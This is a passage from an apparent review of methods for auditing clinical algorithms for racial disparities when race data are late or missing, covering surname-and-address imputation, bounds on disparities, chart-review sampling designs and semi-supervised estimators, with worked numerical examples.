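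More cases with a documented race would narrow the interval but would not show whether those patients resemble the rest. Based on the published totals, the software's error rate was about 7.2% in cases with a recorded race and 5.9% in all the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if these overall rates were identical, the gap in error rates between white and non-white patients could differ where race is unknown.

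### American rules on race data

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 no general rule required American health care organisations to record race in a standard way or by a deadline. The federal government last revised its standard categories in 2024, but institutions still differ in how they record race. Some patients and staff distrust the question, and hospitals and insurers collect the answers separately.

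Federal reporting rules were limited. Starting in 2016, Medicaid required states to plan assessments of health disparities, but implementation was late and reporting became voluntary. A 2023 regulation requires states to report a core set of quality measures by race starting in 2027. The federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid also announced a measure for which hospitals report whether they prioritize equity but do not have to calculate disparities.

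Some states have gone further. Michigan has published data on health disparities every year since 2011, and its Medicaid programme ties some payments to reducing disparities on five measures, including diabetes tests and cervical cancer screening. California passed a law in 2022 that requires hospitals to submit yearly equity reports with an action plan, the first due in mid-2025.

These were the rules as of June 2025. Some had not yet taken effect, so their status may have changed since. They concern how often patients in each group receive care or fall ill, so an organisation could comply with all of them without ever comparing an algorithm's errors by race.

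### Race that arrives after the audit

Most datasets show only whether a patient's race is on record today, not when it was recorded. Gosciak and colleagues used the American Family Cohort, which shows both. It collects records from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 states. Whenever a practice changes a patient's data, the dataset adds a new time-stamped entry and keeps the old one, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have known on any past date.

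The study included 5,310,700 adults whose race eventually appeared in the data. Each patient's delay ran from the earliest reporting opportunity until their race appeared. That opportunity was the later of two dates: when the patient's date of birth was first entered, and when the practice first reported race for any patient.

By this definition, 73% of patients had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days. The time stamps show when information reached the central registry, but a clinic may have had it earlier, so the figures better reflect the delay an outside auditor would face than the delay at the clinic. The researchers excluded about 900,000 patients whose race never appeared or was unreadable to their software, so the figures understate the problem in that respect.

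The published shares imply that race was recorded late for about 75% of white patients, 73% of Black patients and 67% of Hispanic patients, which may not be the order one would expect. Differences in health and care were larger than these differences by race.

| | Race recorded without delay | Race recorded late |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| High blood pressure | 20.2% | 26.9% |
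| Had an HbA1c test | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Had an electrocardiogram | 18.6% | 29.8% |

Patients who saw their doctors more often waited longer to have their race and ethnicity recorded. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that complicated cases create more paperwork, which may delay the demographic details. They found little sign that patients' reluctance to answer was responsible. Delays were also more common in practices whose data the registry collected at intervals, and less common where the medical records were connected to a system for billing and administration.

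To measure the effect on disparities, the researchers took 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018 and held their health outcomes for that quarter constant. They calculated how common each outcome was in each racial group, first with the race data available when the quarter ended and again as more arrived. The share of patients with a recorded race rose from 59% at the start to 99.85% three years later.

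The first estimates were nearly always too low, because the missing patients were sicker and had more tests. Across all groups and six outcomes, the average error was 2.15 percentage points. The largest national error was 5.56 points, for HbA1c testing in Hispanic patients.

A disparity is the difference between two such rates, so errors of the same size cancel out. The rate of HbA1c testing was 5.3 points too low for both Black and white patients, so the gap between them barely changed. For electrocardiograms, the errors were 4.9 points for white patients and 1.1 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap between those groups was off by almost four points. The early data for this test showed the disparity in the wrong direction in 14% of comparisons between groups.

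Errors were often larger in smaller areas. In 37 states, the average error in a group's rate was at least as large as the national figure. An early assessment in Arkansas would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimated rates were off by more than 10 points.

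Small numbers help explain the practice-level errors. Suppose a practice has 20 Black patients but has recorded race for only 12. If three of those 12 have high blood pressure, the early rate is 25%. If four of the other eight also have it, the true rate is 35%. The 10-point error comes from only two more diagnoses among the late entries than expected at the early rate. Figures are therefore least reliable for individual practices, including those that must act on their own figures.

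Delays distorted the estimates more in early 2017 than in 2018, and only slightly in early 2019. Gosciak and colleagues did not audit an algorithm, so it is unknown how much delays distort error rates. But an auditor who drops patients without a recorded race would lose sicker patients first, which can shift error rates, as incomplete clinical records can. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a provider could benefit from the delays, by accident or on purpose, and get a more favourable audit.

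### Estimating race from a name and an address

Auditors who can't wait for patients' race data often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG combines census data on how people with a patient's surname describe their race with census data on the racial makeup of the patient's neighbourhood. The full method covers six groups, but the example here uses three, for an invented patient called Ms Carter.

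1. Look up her surname. In this example, 60% of people with the name are white and 36% are Black.
2. Look up her neighbourhood, and divide each group's share of its residents by the group's share of the national population. Black people make up 36% of the neighbourhood and 12% of the country, so they are three times as common there as elsewhere.
3. Multiply the results of the first two steps for each group.
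4. Divide each product by the sum of all three, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the surname | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Neighbourhood residents | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| National population | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Neighbourhood share ÷ national share | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.68 |
| Surname share × ratio | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| Estimated probability | 29% | 69% | 2% |

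From her surname alone, Ms Carter is probably white. Her address changes that to a 69% chance that she is Black.

The multiplication assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This can fail if, for example, recent African immigrants have different surnames from other Black Americans and live in different neighbourhoods. The method also assumes that a clinic's patients resemble the census population. If a clinic in Ms Carter's neighbourhood mainly attracts its white residents, the 69% estimate is too high. A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names.

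BISG distinguishes members of the larger groups from everyone else well, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. Its AUC is 0.77 for multiracial people and only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. These figures come from a 2009 evaluation cited in *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024). Even accurate guesses about individuals don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a disparity, because the estimate also depends on which people BISG misclassifies.

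### Assigning patients to one group or dividing them between groups

An auditor can use Ms Carter's probabilities in two ways. The simpler one assigns her to her likeliest group, so she counts as Black. Auditors often require a minimum probability, and with a minimum of 80% she would drop out of the audit. The alternative is weighting, in which she counts as 0.69 of a Black patient and 0.29 of a white one. If p<sub>i</sub> is patient i's probability of belonging to a group, and Y<sub>i</sub> equals 1 if the patient has the outcome, then

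weighted rate for the group = sum of p<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub> / sum of p<sub>i</sub>

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed both approaches using loan data. American lenders are not allowed to require car loan applicants to state their race, so a regulator had used BISG to estimate race in a discrimination case that cost one lender $98 million. Critics complained that the method exaggerated disparities, but nobody knew why it would.

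One of their examples has two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. In the rich one, 70 people belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged group, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only addresses counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and finds a gap of 100 points. Every mistaken assignment widens the gap, because everyone wrongly counted as advantaged got a loan and no one wrongly counted as disadvantaged did.

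Weighting gives the correct 40 points here, but only because neighbours of different races have the same chance of a loan. In the second row of the table, another of their examples, the lender favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours by 10 points. In the third row, the lender has the opposite preference. The weighted figures in all three rows follow from the formula.

| Approval within each neighbourhood | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
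|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged group 10 points higher | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Advantaged group 10 points higher | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting gives each applicant the average result for the neighbourhood, so it cannot detect different treatment of neighbours. Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the error in a group's weighted rate is

−(average covariance of group membership and outcome among people with the same proxies) / (group's share of the population)

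If members of the group have the outcome more often than others with the same name and address, the covariance is positive and the weighted rate is too low. Weighting makes the disparity look smaller than it is when the lender or an algorithm treats the disadvantaged group worse than its neighbours, which is the case an auditor most needs to detect.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. When they estimated race from census tract alone, assigning each person to one group overstated racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them. Lowering the minimum probability for assigning a group reduced the overstatement, but they attribute this to two opposite errors that happened to offset each other. Raising the minimum from 50% to 90% also excluded more people from the audit, increasing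 the share of applicants without an assigned race from 6.5% to 63%.

### Imputation applied to late records

Gosciak and colleagues used BIFSG probabilities as weights for patients whose race was still unknown and compared the results with the later, nearly complete data. The average error in the groups' rates fell for all six outcomes, though sometimes only slightly. The average error in the disparities between groups fell significantly for only three outcomes: diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests.

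Without imputation, the early rates were too low for nearly every group. Imputation often made them too high for minority groups but never for white patients, which distorted the gaps between minority and white patients.

Part of the reason may be that small probabilities add up. If 10,000 white patients each have a 1% estimated chance of being American Indian or Alaska Native, they count as 100 such patients, possibly more than the real number in the data. Patients with late race entries were sicker than average and mostly white, so counting them this way would raise the smaller group's apparent rate of illness. It would also explain why a method that classifies most individuals well can still estimate group differences poorly.

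### The range of disparities that two datasets allow

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, examined which disparities are possible instead of producing a single estimate. Their auditor has two datasets and cannot match individuals between them. One contains the algorithm's decisions, the true outcomes, and each person's name and address, but not race. The other, such as the census, contains race, names and addresses but no decisions or outcomes.

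Suppose that 100 patients share a surname and neighbourhood. The census data imply that 70 are Black and 30 white, and the hospital's data show that the algorithm flagged 30 of the 100. The flagged patients could all be Black or all be white, and both datasets would look the same. In general, if a share a of these patients is Black and a share d is flagged, then

max(0, a + d − 1) ≤ share who are Black and flagged ≤ min(a, d)

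The auditor calculates these limits for every combination of surname and neighbourhood and adds them up. The next table shows this calculation for two areas with 100 patients each. Of the 200 patients, half are Black and half are white. The algorithm flags 30 patients in the first area and 20 in the second. In one version, address predicts race fairly well, and in the other, very well.

| | 70% of each area is one race | 95% of each area is one race |
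|---|---|---|
| Black patients in the two areas | 70 and 30 | 95 and 5 |
| Share of Black patients flagged | 0% to 50% | 25% to 35% |
| Black rate minus white rate | −50 to +50 points | 0 to +20 points |
| Estimate from weighting | +4 points | +9 points |

Even when an address predicts race with 95% accuracy, the algorithm might flag Black patients anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points more often than the other group. Weighting gives one figure from this range without showing the others.

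Kallus and colleagues proved that more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. A disparity has only one possible value if the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decisions and outcomes, or if the auditor assumes that race is unrelated to decisions and outcomes among people with the same proxy values. Weighting relies on the last assumption, which Kallus and colleagues consider unrealistic for names and addresses because these capture only part of the connection between race and someone's circumstances. The same reasoning gives bounds on true positive rates and predictive values.

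The usefulness of the range depends on the proxies. In the mortgage data, the range was wide when location and income were the proxies, and a mild extra assumption only slightly narrowed the income-based range. The range was narrow in a study of doses for the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race closely, but few auditors have genetic data. A wide range that excludes zero still establishes that a disparity exists, though not how large it is.

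### False negative rates with estimated race

Many audits compare missed cases, and Chen and colleagues had analysed only how often each group gets a favourable decision. Wastvedt and colleagues extended the theory to false negative rates and similar measures. If Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a patient with the disease and D<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a flagged patient, the weighted false negative rate of a group is

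F<sub>w</sub> = sum of p<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>(1 − D<sub>i</sub>) / sum of p<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>

They proved that its error depends on how wrong the group probabilities are among two sets of patients, the cases that the model missed and the cases that it detected. Let ε be the average estimated probability minus the group's true share among missed cases, and ε′ the same difference among detected cases. With F as the false negative rate for all patients and s as the group's true share of all cases, the error in a large sample is

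F<sub>w</sub> − true rate = [F(1 − F<sub>w</sub>)ε − F<sub>w</sub>(1 − F)ε′] / s

Suppose a model detected a disease in 700 of the 1,000 patients who had it and missed the other 300. The average estimated probability of being Black is 20% in both sets, so the weighted false negative rate for Black patients is 30%, the same as for everyone. If Black patients actually make up 27% of the missed cases and 17% of the detected ones, then ε is −0.07 and ε′ is +0.03, and the model missed 81 of 200 Black patients, or 40.5%. The weighted rate is therefore off by −10.5 points, which is also the error the formula gives.

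If the probabilities had instead been three points too high in both sets, the errors would have cancelled out and the weighted rate of 30% would have been correct. Overestimating a group's size overall therefore distorts the rate less than errors that differ between missed and detected cases.

An auditor without data on patients' true race cannot calculate ε and ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues treat them as sensitivity parameters. The auditor chooses a plausible range for each, such as −0.03 to +0.03, and recalculates the false negative rate at the extremes. The third unknown, s, may be available from published research on how common the disease is in each group. Repeating the calculation on resampled data accounts for the uncertainty due to chance. In their simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 patients, chance usually mattered more than errors in the group probabilities.

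They also derived a simpler limit, which holds if ε and ε′ have the same sign:

size of the error ≤ (1 + F<sub>w</sub>) × |1 − estimated share of cases / true share of cases|

If BISG estimated that Black patients made up 21% of cases and the true figure was 20%, a weighted rate of 30% would be off by at most 6.5 points, provided the condition held. In the example with 1,000 cases, the estimated and true shares are both 20%, so the limit would be zero, but the error is 10.5 points. Opposite signs are expected if the model misses more Black patients than white patients with the same surname and neighbourhood. The disparity that the auditor is looking for can therefore make the limit fail, even though the condition held in nearly all of the researchers' simulations.

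The researchers applied the sensitivity analysis to a model based on SCORE, a tool that helps doctors decide which women need a bone scan. Using claims from women on Medicare, they predicted who would be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture, based on factors such as age, weight and rheumatoid arthritis. They estimated false positive and false negative rates in a test set of 100,000 women. The analysis left out Asian and multiracial women because the researchers could not find accurate figures on how common osteoporosis was in those groups.

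They first set the errors in the group probabilities to the levels seen in a large set of insurance enrolment data, and then to 5%, 10% and 20% of each group's true share. With errors at the level of their version of BIFSG, the disparities hardly changed, and Hispanic women still had low false positive rates and Black women low false negative rates. Some differences in false positive rates remained at larger errors, as long as the errors in race were unrelated to the model's mistakes. In the worst case, with 20% errors perfectly correlated with those mistakes, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the audit could not establish any difference between them.

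Wastvedt and colleagues consider 20% extreme. They think the two kinds of error are probably unrelated, because they see no reason why women whose osteoporosis is hard to predict should have unusual surnames for their race. However, the errors would also be related if the model worked less well for Black women than for white women with similar names and addresses, and an audit should not assume that it works equally well for both. The case study had no self-reported race for the women in the test set, so it shows how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions but not which assumption is right.

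### What an audit should disclose

Missing group data also affect developers who use an audit to choose between ways to make a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated such audits with American census survey data on income, employment, public health insurance and moving house. Each audit compared five methods, including ordinary training with no fairness correction, and recommended one. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex data from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

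Hiding race and sex changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But when Tomar reran the audit with complete data and a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the new seed also changed which people were in the sample. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on the same people might have been more stable than some of the audits with missing data.

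The study also used everyone's true race and sex to measure disparities and choose the winning method, so only the methods had to work with incomplete data. A hospital that does not know its patients' race lacks it for the audit too, so the result does not contradict the errors that Gosciak and colleagues found in measured disparities. The result does show that a change in an audit's conclusion means little unless readers know how often the conclusion changes anyway.

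Tomar proposes nine disclosures for every audit:

- the methods it compared;
- the rule for choosing between them;
- any methods that produced identical predictions;
- how often the result changes in a rerun with complete data;
- how many people's group is known and unknown;
- whether the gaps are random, and whose data are missing;
- disparities between combined groups, such as Black women and white men;
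- accuracy for the group that the model serves worst;
- which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns.

Most of these require no new data. New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to state how many people's demographic category is unknown. The prior authorization audit meets this part of the standard, since it reports that race was missing in 6,226 cases. It does not describe how those cases differ from the rest, although the company had the age, sex and insurance type of many of the patients and could have made the comparison. For records that are filled in over time, an audit should also give the date the auditor extracted the race data, although Tomar's list does not include this date.

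## Audit designs that check a sample of records

An auditor can replace many of the assumptions discussed so far with evidence by having clinicians establish the true status of some patients. The usual method is chart review, in which a clinician reads a patient's full record, including the free-text notes. Few hospitals can afford to review every chart, so the auditor must choose which charts to review and account for that choice in the calculations.

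In a two-phase design, the auditor first collects inexpensive data for every patient, such as the model's decisions, diagnosis codes and the patient's group. The auditor then uses these data to set each patient's probability of selection for chart review, and draws a random sample with those probabilities. The true outcomes of the other patients remain missing. Because selection depends only on the data collected for everyone, and not on unrecorded signs like those doctors may use when deciding whom to test, these outcomes are missing at random (MAR) by design.

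### Whose charts to review

A simple random sample of all patients is usually a poor choice. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority group, and 9% of each group are ill. A random sample of 400 charts would include about 20 from the minority group, and about two of those patients would be ill. Two cases are too few to estimate a true positive rate, so the auditor has to sample the smaller group at a higher rate.

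Auditors also need to sample unflagged patients deliberately, because these patients include every case the model missed. An auditor who reviewed only flagged patients could calculate the positive predictive value but would find a true positive rate of 100% in every group. Missed cases are rare among unflagged patients, so reviewers may have to read dozens of charts to find one.

The auditor can also sample by diagnosis code. If the sample from each group includes flagged and unflagged patients, both with and without the code, it also provides the label error rates that the earlier correction formulas require.

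### A gap created by the review plan

Patients sampled at different rates stand for different numbers of people. If π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the auditor selects patient i for review, that patient's weight is 1/π<sub>i</sub>, and

estimated missed cases = sum of 1/π<sub>i</sub> over reviewed patients who are ill but unflagged

Statisticians call this a Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The next table applies it to two groups of 2,000 patients each. The model flagged 200 patients in each group, and reviewers read all 400 charts. For unflagged patients, they read one in ten charts in group A and one in two in group B.

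| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases among the 200 flagged patients | 120 | 120 |
| Unflagged patients | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Unflagged patients reviewed | 180 | 900 |
| True cases among them | 6 | 30 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 2 |
| Estimated missed cases | 60 | 60 |
| True positive rate, unweighted | 95% | 80% |
| True positive rate, weighted | 67% | 67% |
| False positive rate, unweighted | 31% | 8% |
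| False positive rate, weighted | 4% | 4% |

Without weights, the model seems to miss 5% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. The gap comes entirely from the review plan. Reviewers read five times as many charts of unflagged patients in group B, so they found five times as many missed cases. The unweighted false positive rates are wrong in the opposite direction, because the calculation leaves out most of group A's healthy, unflagged patients.

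Weighting removes this bias but not the uncertainty due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from 49% to 81% in group A and from 61% to 72% in group B. The audit therefore cannot rule out a gap of about 17 points in either direction. If reviewers had instead read 540 charts of unflagged patients in each group, for the same total, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 12 points.

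### Reviewing all flagged patients and some of the others

The interval formulas come from *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026). Under partial verification, the algorithm's output is available for everyone, but the true outcome is known only for patients whose records someone checked. The paper covers algorithms that use diagnosis codes and treatments to identify who has had a disease, though the same calculations apply to a risk model. In its design, reviewers check every flagged patient and a simple random sample of the rest.

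They tested it on simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients, with 162 combinations of disease prevalence, algorithm accuracy and sample size. Ignoring the sampling plan made the true positive rate too high by an average of 13 percentage points and the specificity (one minus the false positive rate) too low by 38 points. With weights, the average error in the true positive rate was about half a percentage point, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

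These results depend on the sample being random. When the researchers made ill patients slightly more likely to be reviewed than healthy patients with similar predicted risk, the estimated true positive rates were too low. This imbalance could occur in practice if reviewers discard charts with too little information to judge and healthy patients' charts contain less information.

Tang and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which directs reviewers to the patients whom the algorithm is most likely to have missed:

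1. Divide the unflagged patients into five equal strata by predicted risk.
2. Review a random pilot sample and estimate how common missed cases are in each stratum.
3. Calculate how much precision the audit would gain by allocating the remaining reviews in proportion to N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>, where N<sub>h</sub> is the number of patients in stratum h and S<sub>h</sub> the standard deviation of their outcomes. This is called Neyman allocation.
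4. If the variance would fall by more than about 9%, use that allocation. Otherwise, continue with simple random sampling.

The standard deviation is 0.30 in a stratum where 10% of patients are missed cases and 0.10 in a stratum where 1% are, so the first stratum gets three times as many reviews if the two are the same size.

Even when missed cases were concentrated among patients with high predicted risk, adaptive sampling reduced the typical error by only about 4%. The researchers then tested both designs on an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence, using records from 3,336 patients at Duke University. Reviewers had read every chart, so the researchers could draw repeated samples and compare each estimate with the full result. Adaptive sampling was slightly better for recurrence within four years but slightly worse for three and five years. A pilot of 75 charts contains too few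 missed cases to show which patients the others are among.

In the Duke data, too, such estimates are uncertain even for a whole cohort. The algorithm detected 63% of recurrences within three years, but with 125 reviews of unflagged patients, 95% of the estimates of that percentage fell between 45% and 87%.

The researchers did not compare groups, and a random sample of 125 charts would have been too small for a reliable racial comparison. Black patients made up 24% of the cohort, so the sample would include about 30 of their charts. Only 1.7% of unflagged patients had a missed recurrence within three years. If that rate applied to Black patients, about six in ten samples of this size would contain no missed case among them, and the auditor would estimate that the algorithm detected all their recurrences. But finding no missed cases in 30 charts is compatible with a missed-recurrence rate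 of one in ten.

### Stopping once the result is clear

Another way to save effort is to review charts in waves and stop when the result is precise enough. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (Wang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes an FDA-funded project that tried this to check a set of insurance codes meant to identify intentional self-harm among 62,129 adults with obesity in the Mass General Brigham hospital system.

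The researchers reviewed charts in waves of ten, five from patients with a self-harm code and five from patients without one whose notes contained a related term. They planned to stop when the 95% interval for the predictive value lay entirely above or entirely below 75%. They met this criterion after 120 charts, when the estimate was 60% (interval 47% to 72%). To check the rule, they reviewed all 530 charts and found a value of 63%. Stopping early would have avoided 77% of the reviews.

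Software that highlighted relevant terms in the notes also cut the median review time from 11.4 minutes to 6.0 minutes in a comparison using 40 charts.

The stopping rule worked for the predictive value but not for missed cases. At the stopping point, the estimated true positive rate was 93%, with an interval from 21% to 94%. After reviewers had checked all 530 charts, it was 82% (49% to 92%). Most of the drop came from one missed case among the 265 reviewed patients without a code, each of whom counted as about 54 patients in the estimate.

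Another 47,308 patients had neither a code nor a related term in their notes, and the researchers assumed that none of them had harmed themselves. If one in 1,000 had, the true positive rate would fall from 82% to about 73%. In a fairness audit, this assumption would make the model look better than it is in any group whose notes are sparse.

A fairness audit would therefore need a different stopping rule. The auditor could continue until the interval for the gap in true positive rates is narrow enough, or until the interval for each group's rate is. A rule based on all patients together would usually end the review before the auditor knew much about the smallest group.

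Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, simulated chart reviews in waves of 100 charts. They compared simple random sampling, two kinds of stratified sampling and Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling often did about as well as Neyman allocation. How close the algorithm's true predictive value was to the threshold usually mattered more than the sampling method. With a threshold of 75%, an algorithm with a predictive value of 40% needed only one wave, while one with a value of 80% needed about three and a half.

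That last figure is for Bayesian intervals, which treat the predictive value as uncertain and update the estimate after each wave. The same review took about nine waves with intervals designed to remain valid however often someone checks them. Bayesian intervals need fewer waves, but they do not guarantee the same protection against stopping on a lucky result. An auditor with an interest in the outcome should use the stricter intervals or fix the number of charts in advance.

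### Using the patients nobody reviewed

After the reviews, an auditor still has the model's scores for thousands of unreviewed patients. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use these scores to make a small sample more informative. Semi-supervised methods combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Theirs, called Infairness, has three steps:

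1. In each group, use the reviewed patients to fit a regression that predicts the true outcome from the model's score, its decision and other available data, such as age and insurance type.
2. Apply the regression to every unreviewed patient in the group to get an estimated probability of illness, m<sub>i</sub>.
3. Calculate the fairness measures from these probabilities. With D<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 for flagged patients, the true positive rate is

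sum of D<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub> / sum of m<sub>i</sub>

The method corrects for a sample that happens to contain an unusual mix of scores. Suppose that 10% of a group's unflagged patients have scores just below the threshold and that 15% of these are ill, compared with 2% of the other unflagged patients. Overall, 3.3% of the group's unflagged patients are ill, as in the worked example. If 14% of the reviewed patients happen to have scores just below the threshold, then on average reviewers would find illness in 3.8% of the patients they review, and the estimated true positive rate would be 64% instead of 67%. The regression uses the correct share, 10%, which can be calculated from the scores of all patients.

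The regression can be wrong about individual patients without biasing the audit. Because the regression includes the model's score and decision, its errors average out to zero among flagged patients and among unflagged ones, at least in large samples. A better regression makes the audit more precise.

An older semi-supervised method lacks this protection because it assumes a particular relationship between the scores and the outcome. In one simulation where that assumption was false, with 400 reviewed patients and 20,000 others, the older method understated the gap between groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 reviewed patients, that rate dropped below 40% because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. The intervals from Infairness still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time, although they became less reliable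 when a group had only about 40 reviewed patients.

Gao and Gronsbell also audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries in the intensive care database MIMIC-III. They had expert labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. They found no significant difference between white and non-white patients in true or false positive rates. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone, making the intervals about a quarter narrower. Matching that precision by review alone would take at least 670 more labels, or about 110 hours at ten minutes per summary.

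The method assumes that the reviewed patients are a simple random sample, either overall or within each group, so it cannot be applied directly when reviewers check every flagged patient but only some of the others. Gao and Gronsbell say that such samples would also need inverse probability weights. Data from unreviewed patients cannot correct reviewers' mistakes, because the regression is fitted to the reviewers' labels.

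### Recovering missing values with a language model

Chart review can also recover missing predictors. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, studied an index of ten measurements that reflects the physical effects of long-term stress. In their data from 1,000 patients at a North Carolina hospital, about 40% of the measurements were missing.

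Reviewers had already searched the charts of 100 patients for related diagnoses. For example, if a patient had a diabetes diagnosis but no HbA1c result, the reviewers recorded the HbA1c as unhealthy. The search took 100 hours and recovered 45 of 413 missing values.

The researchers then automated the search. They used a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to expand the clinicians' list of search terms, without giving it any patient data. A simple program matched the terms to diagnosis codes, and two clinicians checked the matches. With the checked list, the program also recovered 45 of the 413 values, and across all 1,000 patients it recovered 531 of 4,009. Without the clinicians' examples, the language model's terms recovered only three values in the 100 reviewed patients.

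The program and the reviewers recovered the same number of values, but not all the same ones. The program filled in 28 missing results for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, while the reviewers filled in 10. The reviewers had ignored some infections they considered irrelevant, and they recovered more of certain other measurements. C-reactive protein accounted for 327 of the 531 values recovered in the full sample, so most of the gain depends on whether an infection code is good evidence of a high result.

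Using this method in a fairness audit could introduce a new bias, because it can fill in only unhealthy values, and only for patients who already have a related diagnosis. If doctors diagnose diabetes less often in group 2, the program will recover fewer of that group's high HbA1c values, and group 2 will look healthier by comparison. The researchers did not report recovery rates by group, so an auditor should check them before using the recovered values.

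### Breaking an audit on purpose

Audits can also fail because of their own methods. *KAISEN* tested this by creating artificial patients with known disparities and then violating the assumptions of its audit tool. It simulated 16 disease models and compared patients by 15 characteristics, including race, income and insurance.

One part of the tool tries to identify the cause of a disparity. It replaces certain predictors with values typical of a better-off group and measures how much the model's predictions change. A large change suggests that the model relies on misleading predictors. The tool also measures whether predictions and labels disagree more in the affected group than elsewhere, which would suggest faulty labels. It compares both results with those from an otherwise identical dataset that has no added disparity.

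The tool was correct in all 144 cases where there was at most one cause and it examined the right predictors. When the developers introduced both causes at once, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 cases and to the labels in 27, because it can report only one cause. When the model was the cause but the tool examined unrelated predictors, it was wrong in all 48 cases. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, and it gave no warning that anything was wrong.

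A hospital also has no copy of its data without the disparity to use for comparison. The simulated label errors were random flips, which make labels disagree with the model's predictions. If a model has learned from records that consistently omit certain cases, its predictions agree with the faulty labels, so this test would probably find nothing. Chart review could still reveal the omitted cases if the notes mention them.

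The developers also calculated the smallest gap each comparison could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap in true positive rates,

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of true cases in the smallest group and p is a typical rate, which they set at 0.30. In their data, the smallest racial group had about nine cases, so only a gap of about 60 percentage points would be reliably detectable. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. The audit therefore could not show that the models treated age groups equally. By the same formula, detecting a five-point gap requires about 1,300 true cases in each group.

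KAISEN also monitors disparities after a model enters use. At its middle alarm setting, it detected 40 of 48 worsening disparities but raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed disparities came from another. A hospital therefore cannot assume an alarm threshold tuned elsewhere will work for its own patients.

Based on these simulations, auditors who find no disparity should report the smallest gap they could have detected and the predictors they examined.

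### Preset checks and repairs

*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) presents a procedure for developers to check for and repair four data problems without waiting for a full investigation: groups that are under-represented in the data, predictors that act as proxies for group, suspicious or incomplete records, and changes over time.

They tested parts of it on 101,766 hospital stays by American patients with diabetes, using a model that predicted readmission within 30 days. The repaired model included missingness indicators and gave more weight to under-represented racial groups in training. These weights adjust the mix of patients the model learns from but, unlike chart review, do not correct errors in recorded outcomes.

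| | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Largest racial gap in the share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Lowest true positive rate of any racial group ÷ highest | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The repair made the shares of patients flagged more equal but seemed to make the true positive rates less equal. The change in true positive rates is uncertain because some groups had few readmissions and the confidence intervals overlap widely. On a second dataset of artificial Medicare claims, the gap in the share flagged increased from 69 to 73 percentage points.

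Another repair sent suspicious records to the model that handled missing values better. It affected only 1% of the test records and hardly changed the results. The researchers did not run the planned repair for proxies because they lacked the final thresholds, or the one for changes over time because they lacked the necessary dates. They report that their new analysis did not reproduce an earlier draft's claim that both accuracy and fairness had improved.

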